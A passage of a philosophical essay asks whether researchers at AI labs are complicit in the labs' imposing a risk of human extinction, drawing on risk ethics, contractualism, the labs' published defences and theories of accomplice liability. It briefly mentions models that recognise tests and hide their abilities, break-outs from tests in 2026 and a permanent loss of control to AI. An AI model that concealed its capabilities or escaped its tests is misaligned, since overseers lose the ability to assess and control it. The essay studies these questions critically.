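Hurd and Moore can still condemn him, and they can condemn the researcher too if she knowingly helps to run an unreasonable risk. But they would be condemning her for her own recklessness, not for a share in something the lab had done to other people, because the lab might not have done anything to them. A critic would have to wait until harm occurred to call her an accomplice. If she had never thought about the danger, on Hurd's later view she would not be guilty even of recklessness, since *The Innocence of Negligence* (Hurd 2016) rejects the arguments that inadvertent carelessness is morally blameworthy.

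### When nobody is left to complain

Waiting for the harm is usually tolerable because people can hold the wrongdoer responsible afterwards. If the drunk driver kills a cyclist, her family can sue him and the state can prosecute him. After extinction, no one would be left to do either. The argument that follows applies the ex post account to extinction, which Hurd, Moore, Perry and Fried do not discuss in the works described here.

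If the wrong begins only with the catastrophe, the eight billion people alive before it have nothing to complain about yet. After extinction, nobody would be left to make a complaint, or to answer it at the lab. People would have time to do either only if extinction took a while. On Hurd and Moore's version, people alive today may already have a complaint, but they would find out that they had one too late to act on it.

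A milder form of the same problem arises in negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a case of McCarthy's in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, in which scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor, Jones, to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of getting an incurable cancer, and nobody will know for some time whether she has it. If the courts wait until she falls ill, no sum of money is likely to make up for her death. A payment now might be enough, because she might have accepted so small a risk in exchange for money.

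McCarthy thinks people owe compensation for imposing a risk, whether or not harm follows, but he allows them to pay it in different ways. One way is to guarantee full compensation if the harm occurs. The guarantee itself compensates for the risk, so a person who escapes unharmed is owed nothing more. This works for a dented car, but a guarantee of compensation for extinction is worthless because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Another way is to pay at once for the expected loss, which is $10 for a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. On that rule, a lab that imposed a risk of extinction would owe money to everyone alive today. But people who think the lab has not yet wronged anyone cannot call this money redress for a wrong.

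None of this refutes the ex post account. If one of the last two people on Earth murdered the other and died of a heart attack a minute later, the murder would still have been wrong, even though nobody remained to accuse the killer. A wrong can therefore exist when nobody is left to complain, so an ex post account can treat extinction as a wrong without contradiction. The account is still limited, because one reason it matters whether someone has wronged us is that we may then demand an explanation or redress, and under this account people would be entitled to demand these for extinction only once nobody was left to do so. This limit does not apply to every catastrophe. A permanent loss of control to AI might leave billions of people alive and entitled to complain, though they might have no court that could do anything about it.

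People who hold the account can still try to prevent the harm, and could restrict the labs for the same reason they would take away the drunk driver's licence. The researcher can reason similarly about her job. Even if she doubts that she is complicit in anything, she may turn out to have helped kill everyone by staying, and she needs a good reason to take that chance.

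## When imposing a risk of catastrophe is unjustified

An employee can be complicit only if the lab is doing something wrong, and a lab does no wrong if it has a good enough reason for the risk it imposes. Premise 2 is that the labs have no such reason. Häggström (2025) defends much the same claim in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starting with an example. Three members of a family are in a taxi when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

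The family would say no. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote the paper when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5, and he compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but a rogue AI could kill eight billion people, while the driver risked four lives. The driver knew the odds, but nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from GPT-5. The driver also asked his passengers first. Häggström thinks all these differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. His conclusion about the stakes is too hasty, because a larger benefit can justify a larger risk, and the labs expect enormous benefits.

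### Expected benefit and expected loss

One test of a risk is whether its expected benefits outweigh its expected losses. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 8,000. Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he does not conclude from this alone that the release would be wrong. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. Someone who trusted them completely would find it hard to justify crossing a street, because doing so has some minute chance of setting off events that end in a world war.

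Counting future generations makes the expected loss even larger. If 10,000 trillion people could yet live on Earth, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates, the same one-in-a-million risk amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström now considers counting future generations an impractical detour, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to worry.

Expected-value calculations are less suspect when the probability of catastrophe is a few per cent, but they must also include the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Suppose that this would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and getting the cures four years sooner would prevent as many.

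The same figures also support going more slowly. A two-year delay would result in 40 million deaths, but it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If so, a lab could fail the test when the alternative is building advanced AI two years later, even if it passes when the alternative is never building it.

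The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction he would accept from developing AI his "Faust parameter," and he puts it at 2%. Below that, he would not consider the danger a good enough reason to stop, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to give his own limit, but he puts the current risk in double digits and thinks that is far too high.

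He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new Claude or Gemini. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98^35, or about 49%, so a developer could stay within the limit every time and still leave humanity more likely to die than survive. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release would have to carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

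This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the main uncertainty is whether a training method produces dangerous models, surviving the first release is some evidence that the next will be safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. But each generation is more capable than the last, so evidence from earlier models may not apply to later ones. In either case, the limit has to apply to the whole programme, or a lab can get round it by assessing smaller parts of the programme separately.

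### Consent

The taxi driver could ask his passengers for consent, but no lab could ask everybody. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient may refuse an operation however much good it would do. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on the difficulty of extending this idea to large engineering projects. If everyone affected had a veto, one objector could stop a power station, and hardly anything would get built. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent.

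Giving each of the world's eight billion people a veto would also rule out even tiny risks. It would forbid a model with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation, a risk Häggström thinks is hardly worth concern. So the lack of everyone's individual consent cannot be enough to make a risk unjustified.

Häggström would settle for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Writing in August 2025, he saw no such consent. An American election would also give no vote to a rice farmer in Laos, which is one reason to want the international agreements he also recommends. Majorities often approve risks that fall mainly on other people, such as those who live beside a new airport. People voting to accept a risk of extinction would be risking their own lives too, so their approval, which the labs do not have, would count for more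 than usual.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Even if people have not consented to a risk, we can ask how the labs could justify it to each person they endanger. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to every individual. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one and do not add them together. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because nobody with a headache has as strong a complaint as the person who would die.

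Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the disagreement with a case from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 would save them all but leave each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 would give each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die, and nobody can tell in advance which.

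Frick recommends Vaccine 2. Suppose that for Ann, one of the children, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so whoever chooses Vaccine 2 can tell each child, "We did what was in your own best interest." Other contractualists recommend Vaccine 1, because with Vaccine 2 some child is virtually certain to die, and that child will have a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

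Philosophers call Frick's approach ex ante and the rival approach ex post, but the terms mean something different here than in the case of the drunk driver. That case raised the question of whether a risky act can wrong people if no harm follows. In the vaccine case, both sides judge the choice at the time of choosing, before any child has died, but they disagree about whether to weigh each child's chances or each child's final fate.

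Judging risks by comparing how each person ends up seems to rule out ordinary activities such as driving. If millions of people drive, somebody will die, and her complaint is stronger than the complaint of anyone who would have to walk if driving were banned. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that principles that truly avoid adding up harms and benefits would prohibit all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

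Weighing chances creates a different problem. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive with permanent disfigurements and lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box (an expected value of about 9.62, rather than 9.52). Frick's view then implies that you should let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter, and it is hard to disagree.

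In both cases some people lose so that others can gain. With Vaccine 2, the virus still kills about 1,000 children, but the rest escape a paralysed leg. Extinction is different because everyone gains or loses together. If the risk is 10%, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that everybody does. Contractualists who weigh final fates can no longer say that somebody is bound to die, and those who weigh chances no longer have to explain why they sacrificed a few people for the rest. For both, much depends on whether the gamble is a good one for each person who has to take it.

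Even a gamble with the same odds for everyone can be much better for some people than for others. An eight-year-old with 75 years ahead of her loses seven and a half of them, on average, from a 10% risk of death. AI would have to make the rest of her life about 11% longer or better to compensate. A man who will die this year without a new treatment has little to lose. If AI would give him ten more years if all goes well, he gains nine on average.

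The lab would be endangering the girl, whereas it did not cause the man's illness. That is the obvious reply to someone who compares only the two complaints and sides with the man because nine years is more than seven and a half. Ambulance drivers do endanger bystanders to save patients, but nobody would let them run a red light with a one in ten chance of killing a child on the crossing.

### The labs' defence

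The people who run the labs say that AI will do immense good and that it would be dangerous to leave it to others. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects AI to let people do far more than steam engines or electricity did. Amodei's father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop people from creating superintelligence. Because it was getting cheaper to build and the number of developers was growing, they thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

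Amodei's version is more cautious. He holds that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the risk depends on how people build the systems and can be very small if they make the right choices. In his view, Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than it would be "if we didn't exist" by developing safety methods and showing that careful practices can succeed commercially. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without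 really arguing for it.

Amodei's phrase "if we didn't exist" sets the baseline with which he compares Anthropic's conduct. Comparisons with different baselines can give different results and all be accurate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% as things stand, would be 12% if Anthropic closed and its rivals carried on, and would be zero if nobody built advanced AI. Compared with the world in which it closes, Anthropic lowers the risk by two percentage points. Compared with the world in which nobody builds the technology, it is one of several companies that together raise the risk by ten points. If the chance would be 8% with Anthropic still in business but moving more slowly, its present speed adds two points.

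The taxi driver could offer a similar defence by saying that if the family gets out, the only other taxi in town will pick them up and its driver will jump the bridge at a 3% risk. If that is true, the family is safer staying with him. But he could keep them in his car and wait for the bridge to come down, so the other driver's recklessness gives him no reason to jump.

A lab's choice is harder, because waiting does not keep its rivals from going ahead. Amodei argues that a company at the front can pull the others towards safer practices. He says he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that his strategy would still work to some extent, though less powerfully, if the company were not leading.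 His story about recruits is evidence that rivals copy good practices, but it does not establish that the copying reduces the risk by more than the acceleration adds to it, and his defence depends on that.

### When every lab says the same

In Häggström's account of how the leading labs began, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and then to xAI. Each time, worry about who would build the technology led to one more company building it. When a lab defends its work by pointing to a careless rival, that rival is usually another lab that has its own defence.

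Suppose there are five equally careful labs, and that if any one of them closed, the other four would hire its staff and the risk of catastrophe would stay at 10%. Each lab could truthfully say that it adds nothing to the risk. Yet if all five stopped, the risk would disappear. If "it would happen anyway" were a complete defence, nobody would be doing wrong by imposing a 10% chance of death on the public. That cannot be right, so a lab is not excused just because it makes no difference.

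Häggström compares the reasoning that "someone else will", combined with market incentives, to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He stresses that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it. The comparison is less damaging to Amodei, who claims that his company makes the world safer, not merely that it makes no difference. If he is right, that is a serious justification, but the least careful lab cannot use it, and a more careful one can use it only for work that lowers the overall risk. The industry could therefore be imposing an unjustified risk while one company in it acts permissibly. Accusing that company's employees of complicity requires showing what their own employer is doing wrong.

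How a lab's rivals would act also depends on what the lab offers them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and they said OpenAI's pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

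The proposed measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on a closely related measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to collaborate. But he added that the measure does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became more capable in other ways.

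These exchanges weaken the defence from rivals. Once both taxi drivers have said they would wait if the other did, neither can keep citing the other's impatience without first trying to reach an agreement. The defence still has some force, because Altman and Brockman did not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules, and developers elsewhere might not join. But a lab that could help bring about such an agreement and does not try is partly responsible for the rivalry it complains about.

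It also matters who sets the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An agreement among the labs might make everyone safer, but the people at risk would still have no say in how much danger was acceptable. Altman and Brockman seem to accept part of this point, since they say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

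### Risks without a reliable number

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A defender of the labs might say this means nobody can call the risk unjustified.

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, gives a reason to doubt this, using a much smaller danger. The owner of a pit bull called Faustus wants to know how much risk she imposes by taking him for a walk. If people in her country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and 365 serious accidents result, the average risk is one in a million per hour. But she also knows things about Faustus, herself and her neighbourhood that affect the risk in ways she cannot quantify, so she has no figure for this dog on this walk. If whether she may walk him depended on such a figure, the question would often have no answer, which Burri finds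 implausible. Burri concludes that moral principles should refer to figures for some broader group, sometimes supplemented by non-numerical considerations, rather than to the size of an individual agent's risk.

Nobody has built a superintelligence before, so there is no broader group to consult, and Burri's positive advice is of limited help. But if a dog owner can act wrongly without anyone knowing the exact risk she imposes, so can a lab.

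Sometimes a risk is unjustified on every plausible estimate of its size. The taxi driver may not know whether his risk is 0.1% or 10%, but saving five minutes doesn't justify either. Estimates for AI range much more widely and the possible benefits are much larger, so this reasoning doesn't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. It could settle smaller questions, such as whether a lab may cut short its safety tests to release a model a week before a competitor.

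Smith distinguishes risk as probability from risk as a matter of what is normal. Roughly, in the second sense, a harm is a serious risk if it could happen without anything unusual going wrong. When a toaster sets fire to a house, people look for a fault. If a company built a superintelligence with no working plan for controlling it and then lost control, few people would think the outcome needed a special explanation. Someone who believed that a lab was about to build such a system this way could therefore object without estimating the odds. Amodei would reply that Anthropic does not intend to build one without adequate safeguards.

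Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk is small. He thinks their present safety tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and running a model to test it may itself be dangerous. The break-outs from tests in 2026 support the last objection, although they fell far short of catastrophe.

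A strict burden of proof can be unreasonable, since nobody can prove that a new technology is safe in every circumstance. It is more reasonable when waiting would produce better evidence. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but they still wrote in their 1946 report that further work on the subject was "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but as Häggström points out, the people in charge did not know it then. Whether they were justified depends partly on how much more they could have learned by waiting, and how much harm the delay would have done. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into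 how to build AI well, and says that researchers could use it if they had more time. A lab that agrees with him has less excuse for moving ahead before researchers have used it.

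## Whether complicity needs a completed harm

Suppose a lab is running an unjustified risk and, as the ex ante account holds, is already doing wrong. Its employees can share in that wrong only if premise 3 is also true, meaning that people can be complicit in something that has hurt nobody. Ordinary cases of complicity make this look doubtful. A getaway driver shares responsibility for a robbery, and if there was no robbery, it is hard to see what he would share responsibility for.

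Theorists disagree about what makes accomplices responsible, even in familiar cases. *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* (2024) reports that scholars "disagree sharply" over whether an accomplice must causally contribute to what the principal does, and that commentators have called this area of law "a disgrace" and a "Gordian knot". Most of the work concerns criminal law, but much of it also addresses moral responsibility. The theories bear on premise 3 because they differ on what an accomplice's help must achieve.

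### Four theories of the accomplice

When a woman pays a hitman to shoot her enemy and he does, she causes the death, but he is the killer. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and that accomplices make theirs through principals. The woman is responsible for what she did, including getting the hitman to shoot.

Gardner thinks someone can be complicit in a crime that would have succeeded without their help. If someone lends a burglar tools and the tools actually help, the lender is complicit even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the tools had no effect on the burglary, the lender only tried to help. Gardner thinks that this may be wrong but is not complicity, just as attempted murder is not murder. He also allows that the principal may be a whole industry, such as the arms trade, with its workers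 as accomplices.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks even this is too strict. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes the main principle of Kutz's 2000 book, that people are accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally take part, "independently of the actual difference I make". One of Kutz's examples is a New Zealand case, *Larkin v Police*. Larkin overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside it. When somebody else shouted "Cops!", he ran, and police soon arrested him. The burglary was already over when he arrived, so the appeal court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Even if he had arrived in time, he would have made no difference to what the burglars did, because they did not know about him and somebody else gave the warning. Kutz would still call him an accomplice in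 that case, because he deliberately took part and his help could have made a difference.

Cases with many contributors also support Kutz's view. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a villain who asks other criminals to help pay for an assassination. Hundreds of small donations arrive, totalling far more than the hitman charges, so no single donation was necessary and some of the money may never be spent. It would be strange if none of the donors shared responsibility for the murder. Bazargan-Forward explains their share by saying that each donor made the villain his or her agent.

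Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, keeps the causal requirement but changes what follows from it. In his main case, a trader sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder, and he commits it. She doesn't particularly want the victim to die. English law would convict her of murder too, but Kaiserman thinks it is wrong to convict people of crimes that somebody else committed. He compares her to one of three people who vote unanimously to elect a chair. No single vote was necessary or sufficient, but each contributed to the result. The killer caused the death and the trader contributed to his causing it, so she is partly responsible for the death. Her share of the responsibility depends on how much she contributed, and it would be small where anyone can easily buy a gun.

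Yeager (1996), in *Helping, Doing, and the Grammar of Complicity*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a causal link. He gives the example of someone who lends an attacker a smock to keep blood off his suit. The law can treat the lender as if he had committed the attack himself, but only by using the word "cause" so loosely that it means very little. Yeager would instead call the lender an "excessive risk-taker". In his view, the lender made crime more likely by supporting a man he knew meant to commit one, and he must answer for that whether or not his support had any effect. Yeager takes the idea from Richard Buxton, who argued in 1969 that people who help with a crime commit their guilty act when they help. Buxton thought the law could tie their guilt to what the principal does later only "by great artificiality of reasoning".

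If Yeager is right, premise 3 is easy to defend, because complicity never requires a harm to have occurred. Kaiserman's theory seems to count against the premise, because he holds people responsible for a share of a harm, and there is no share to assign when no harm has occurred.

### The gun lost on the way home

Kaiserman objects to treating complicity as the creation of a risk. Suppose a trader sells a gun to a customer who plans to kill someone, but the customer loses the gun on the way home and stabs his victim to death instead. The sale made a death more likely, just as it would have if he had used the gun, but the trader didn't help him kill anyone. The same is true if he finds that the victim has already died of a heart attack, or if he changes his mind and gives himself up. If only the risk mattered, the trader would be equally complicit in all these cases. Kaiserman thinks that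 a legal system that distinguishes people who kill from people who only try to kill should also distinguish people who help from people who only try to help.

Yeager can agree that these cases are alike on his view but deny that this is a fault. The trader chose to arm a man she knew to be dangerous, and she had no control over what happened to the gun after he left the shop. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan think about blame in the same way in *Crime and Culpability*. In a review of the book, Alec Walen describes their view that people control their choices but lose control of the results once they have "unleashed a risk of harm". Yeager can still say that the lost gun did not help the killer, while denying that this makes the trader any less to blame.

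Kutz, by contrast, thinks that causation matters in deciding which kinds of help to forbid, but not in deciding whether a particular helper is responsible. Causation explains why we would forbid selling guns to would-be killers but not wishing them good morning, since only the sales tend to get people killed. Once a helper has done something of the dangerous kind, Kutz sees no reason to let her off because she was lucky, so he is willing to extend liability to people whose help fails, as some American statutes already do.

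Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks that results affect how much people are responsible for, and the disagreement about luck extends well beyond complicity. But Kaiserman's objection is that the gun played no part in what the customer did, not that the victim survived. Suppose that the customer had fired the trader's gun at the victim and missed. He would have used her help to commit attempted murder. Someone can therefore hold, against Yeager, that complicity requires the help to play a part in what the wrongdoer does, without holding that it requires harm.

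### Three helpers

Part of the difficulty with premise 3 comes from running together three people who have helped, or tried to help, with something dangerous.

Suppose a foreman signs the inspection sheet for scaffolding with half its ties missing. The scaffolding stands over the pavement for a month and is then taken down without an accident. The foreman helped the firm endanger everyone who walked underneath. The danger is now over, so if it was wrong to endanger them, the wrong is complete.

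Suppose a trader sells a gun to a man who means to kill his brother, and so far the man has only put it in a drawer. The trader may well have acted wrongly. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) discusses people like her, whose conduct is wrong only because it risks enabling someone else to do wrong. But she cannot be an accomplice to murder unless the man commits one.

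In the last case, the customer lost the gun the trader sold and committed murder with a knife instead, so the gun played no part in the killing.

The foreman, like the trader whose gun is still in the drawer, is not complicit in any death. He would have been if the scaffolding had fallen and killed a pedestrian. But unlike the trader, he helped with something that was actually done, because the firm put people in danger for a month. He can share responsibility for that even though no one died.

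Gardner's theory covers the foreman without any change. Gardner writes that an accomplice acts with the result that "the principal commits the wrong", and only some wrongs include a harm. Suppose that a boy keeps his sister talking in the kitchen while their brother reads her diary and puts it back. The brother has wronged her without harming her, and the boy shares in the wrong. On the ex ante account, the firm's wrong was to leave people walking under bad scaffolding. The foreman's help contributed to that wrong, because without his signature the firm would have had to fit the missing ties or close the pavement. So even a theory that requires a real causal result allows complicity without harm, because the required result is that the principal takes the risk, and the firm has already taken it.

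The foreman is harder to fit into Kaiserman's theory. Kaiserman would replace accomplice liability with new crimes of contributing to a harm, and the foreman contributed to no harm. But Kaiserman's account of contribution applies to anything that several events can bring about together, and his examples include an election and the writing of a novel. The foreman's signature contributed to the danger on the pavement much as a vote contributes to an election. If danger can be a bad outcome, Kaiserman could hold the foreman partly responsible for the danger.

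Hurd and Moore would reply that danger is not an outcome, because it only reflects what people know. Kaiserman assumes instead that there are objective probabilities even if everything is determined in advance. The case against the foreman doesn't depend on who is right, because leaving the scaffolding up was an event, whatever a risk is, and he helped to bring it about.

Courts have reasoned similarly about help with a killing. In an Alabama case of 1894 that Kaiserman and Kutz both discuss, four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man. Their brother-in-law, Tally, told the telegraph operator there not to deliver a message warning the man, and the brothers shot him dead. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved him, but the court still held that Tally was an accomplice, because it was enough that he had deprived the victim of "a single chance of life". Kaiserman thinks this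 shows that Tally contributed to the death, while Kutz thinks it stretches the idea of a cause too far. On either reading, the court could be sure that Tally had made the man's position more dangerous.

Kutz adds that if the brothers had fired and missed, Tally would have been an accomplice to attempted murder. The comparison with a lab is imperfect, because the brothers were trying to kill someone and no lab is. Bazargan-Forward also says that the responsibility of people who enable failed attempts needs more discussion. But it would be odd to say that a miss would have cleared Tally of all responsibility.

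This makes premise 3 hard to reject by itself. Someone who says that the foreman shares in no wrong because nobody got hurt usually means that the firm wronged nobody either, and so rejects premise 1. Hurd and Moore are in this position. Anyone who agrees that the firm wronged the pedestrians but denies that it could have an accomplice has to explain why endangering people is different from reading a diary.

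### The mechanic and the street race

In 2005, in Charlotte, North Carolina, two cars were racing down a public street when one driver lost control, hit a utility pole and crashed into a crowd waiting in line outside a Dairy Queen. The impact threw some people out of their shoes, but nobody died. Moriarty, in *Dumb and Dumber*, asks what the law should do about people who recklessly encourage or equip drivers like these. In another of his cases, a young man killed a cyclist after the police had stopped him several times for speeding and racing. His parents had helped him buy the souped-up car.

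In each of these cases somebody was unlucky. To test whether complicity depends on bad luck, suppose a mechanic tunes a car on Thursday for an illegal race on Friday night, raising its top speed from 100 to 120 miles an hour. He knows about the race and knows that the route passes a bus stop. The customer wins, driving at 120 past a dozen people at the stop, and nobody gets hurt.

If the customer wronged the people at the bus stop, the mechanic seems to have helped him do it. A car carries 44% more energy at 120 miles an hour than at 100, and needs much more road to stop. Gardner can say that the mechanic made a difference through the driver. Kutz can say that the mechanic knowingly took part in the race, and would say so even if the driver had never needed the extra speed. For Yeager, the mechanic had taken an excessive risk by Thursday evening. Kaiserman would not hold the mechanic responsible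 for any injury, but the extension of Kaiserman's theory described above makes the mechanic partly responsible for the danger.

Suppose a woman who was at the bus stop finds out who tuned the car and complains to the mechanic. He might reply that nobody got hurt. But the driver could say the same, and if she has a complaint against the driver, that reply does not answer it. The mechanic would need a defense that the driver could not give, for example that he thought the car was going to a racetrack.

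The theories disagree once the story changes slightly. Suppose the tuned engine seizes on the way to the race and the customer borrows an equally fast car from a friend. The people at the bus stop are in just as much danger, but the mechanic's work contributes nothing to that danger. Gardner would say that the mechanic only tried to help. Yeager would blame him as much as before, and Kutz probably would too.

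On Thursday evening, before anybody has raced, the mechanic is in the same position as the trader whose gun is in the drawer. The title of one chapter in Alexander and Ferzan's *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*, "Risking Other People's Riskings", describes that position well. If the customer decides to stay at home, Gardner would not call the mechanic an accomplice to anything.

The help also has to contribute to what makes the race wrong. A friend who paints flames on the bonnet changes the race slightly but does not make it more dangerous. Kutz makes a similar point about someone who gives a killer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one. But if the flames persuaded a nervous driver to enter, the friend would have contributed by encouraging him.

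The case is harder if the mechanic fits better brakes. They make the people at the bus stop safer if the customer was going to race anyway, but they make the race possible if the customer would never have dared to race on the old brakes. Whether the mechanic added to the danger depends on what would have happened without him, and a safety researcher at a frontier lab has to ask the same thing about her own work.

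### Whether this makes complicity too easy

Courts have already held some surprising people to be accomplices. Kaiserman's examples include a person who held a thief's baby while he took cash from a till, and another who brought lunch to a man making illegal liquor so that he could keep working. If complicity does not even require a harm, it might extend to the filling station that sold the racing driver his petrol and the café where he met his rival. Every mechanic who services a family car might even seem complicit in endangering pedestrians.

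An accomplice has to help with a wrong, so a mechanic who keeps ordinary cars on the road is not complicit if ordinary driving is a justified risk. A cashier who sells petrol to a driver for a dangerous race may be complicit, because the race is wrong and the petrol contributes to it. Whether she is depends on what she knew about the race and how much her help mattered. The same questions would arise if the driver had killed someone.

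Requiring a completed harm would also be a poor way to excuse people who gave trivial help. The person who held the baby would still be an accomplice, because the shop lost its money, but the mechanic, whose work added to the danger for a dozen people, would not be. If one of those people had stepped off the kerb at the wrong moment and been hurt, the mechanic would have become an accomplice, though his help would have been just as trivial.

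Some of the worry may come from hearing "complicit" as harsher than it has to be. According to *What is complicity?*, the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish people who contribute nothing to a wrong, people who contribute but are not to blame, and people who are to blame in varying degrees. They put people who share in the wrong as fellow principals in a separate group. On a scheme like this, someone can be complicit without deserving blame. Public opinion seems to leave room for such degrees. Kaiserman cites a survey in England in which nearly 80% of people thought a murder charge inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killer, though this does not show that they thought the helpers had done nothing wrong.

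Gardner also limits complicity by excluding justified help, so a mechanic who tuned the car because the customer was holding his daughter hostage would not be complicit in the race. Gardner also thinks respect for people's freedom is a reason for the law to cover less complicity than morality does. Someone can therefore believe the mechanic in Friday's race was complicit without wanting him arrested.

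These answers create a problem for critics of the labs. If complicity covers slight and blameless contributions, calling someone complicit is no longer much of a criticism. Critics who want to say that a particular researcher has behaved badly have to show more than that she is complicit.

### A wider use of the word

In *Analyzing Complicity in Risk* (2008), the management scholar Jerry Busby applies the term "complicity" directly to risks. He observes that risks sometimes make people angry rather than afraid. When that happens, he argues, somebody thinks that imposing the risk is wrong, so it makes sense to call the people who help produce the risk complicit.

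He lists five grounds for calling someone complicit in a risk, in roughly descending order of strength:

1. causing it;
2. choosing an activity that involves it;
3. consenting to it;
4. benefiting from it;
5. belonging to the group or society that produces it.

In his view, people are more complicit if they know about the risk, and those who deliberately avoid finding out can't use their ignorance as a full excuse.

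Busby tries out the list on passenger boats. He takes a safety regulator's assessment of 47 hazards, such as fires and collisions, and asks how far passengers are complicit in the risks they themselves face, for example by ignoring the crew's instructions or coming aboard drunk. He focuses mostly on people who bear a risk, rather than the staff of a company that imposes one, and asks how much protection those people can reasonably demand. He lists being a poor swimmer as a causal contribution to the risk of an evacuation, though he notes that passengers may have little control over this. He concedes that the idea of complicity looks overextended where there is no wrongdoing.

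Busby's paper is therefore better evidence that people can talk intelligibly about complicity in a risk than that the people he describes have done anything wrong. On his list, somebody who pays for a chatbot could be weakly complicit in the risks of AI because the money helps sustain its development. A senior manager at a lab could also be weakly complicit simply because of her rank, even if she had never suspected any danger. Coxon was presumably accusing his colleagues of something more serious.

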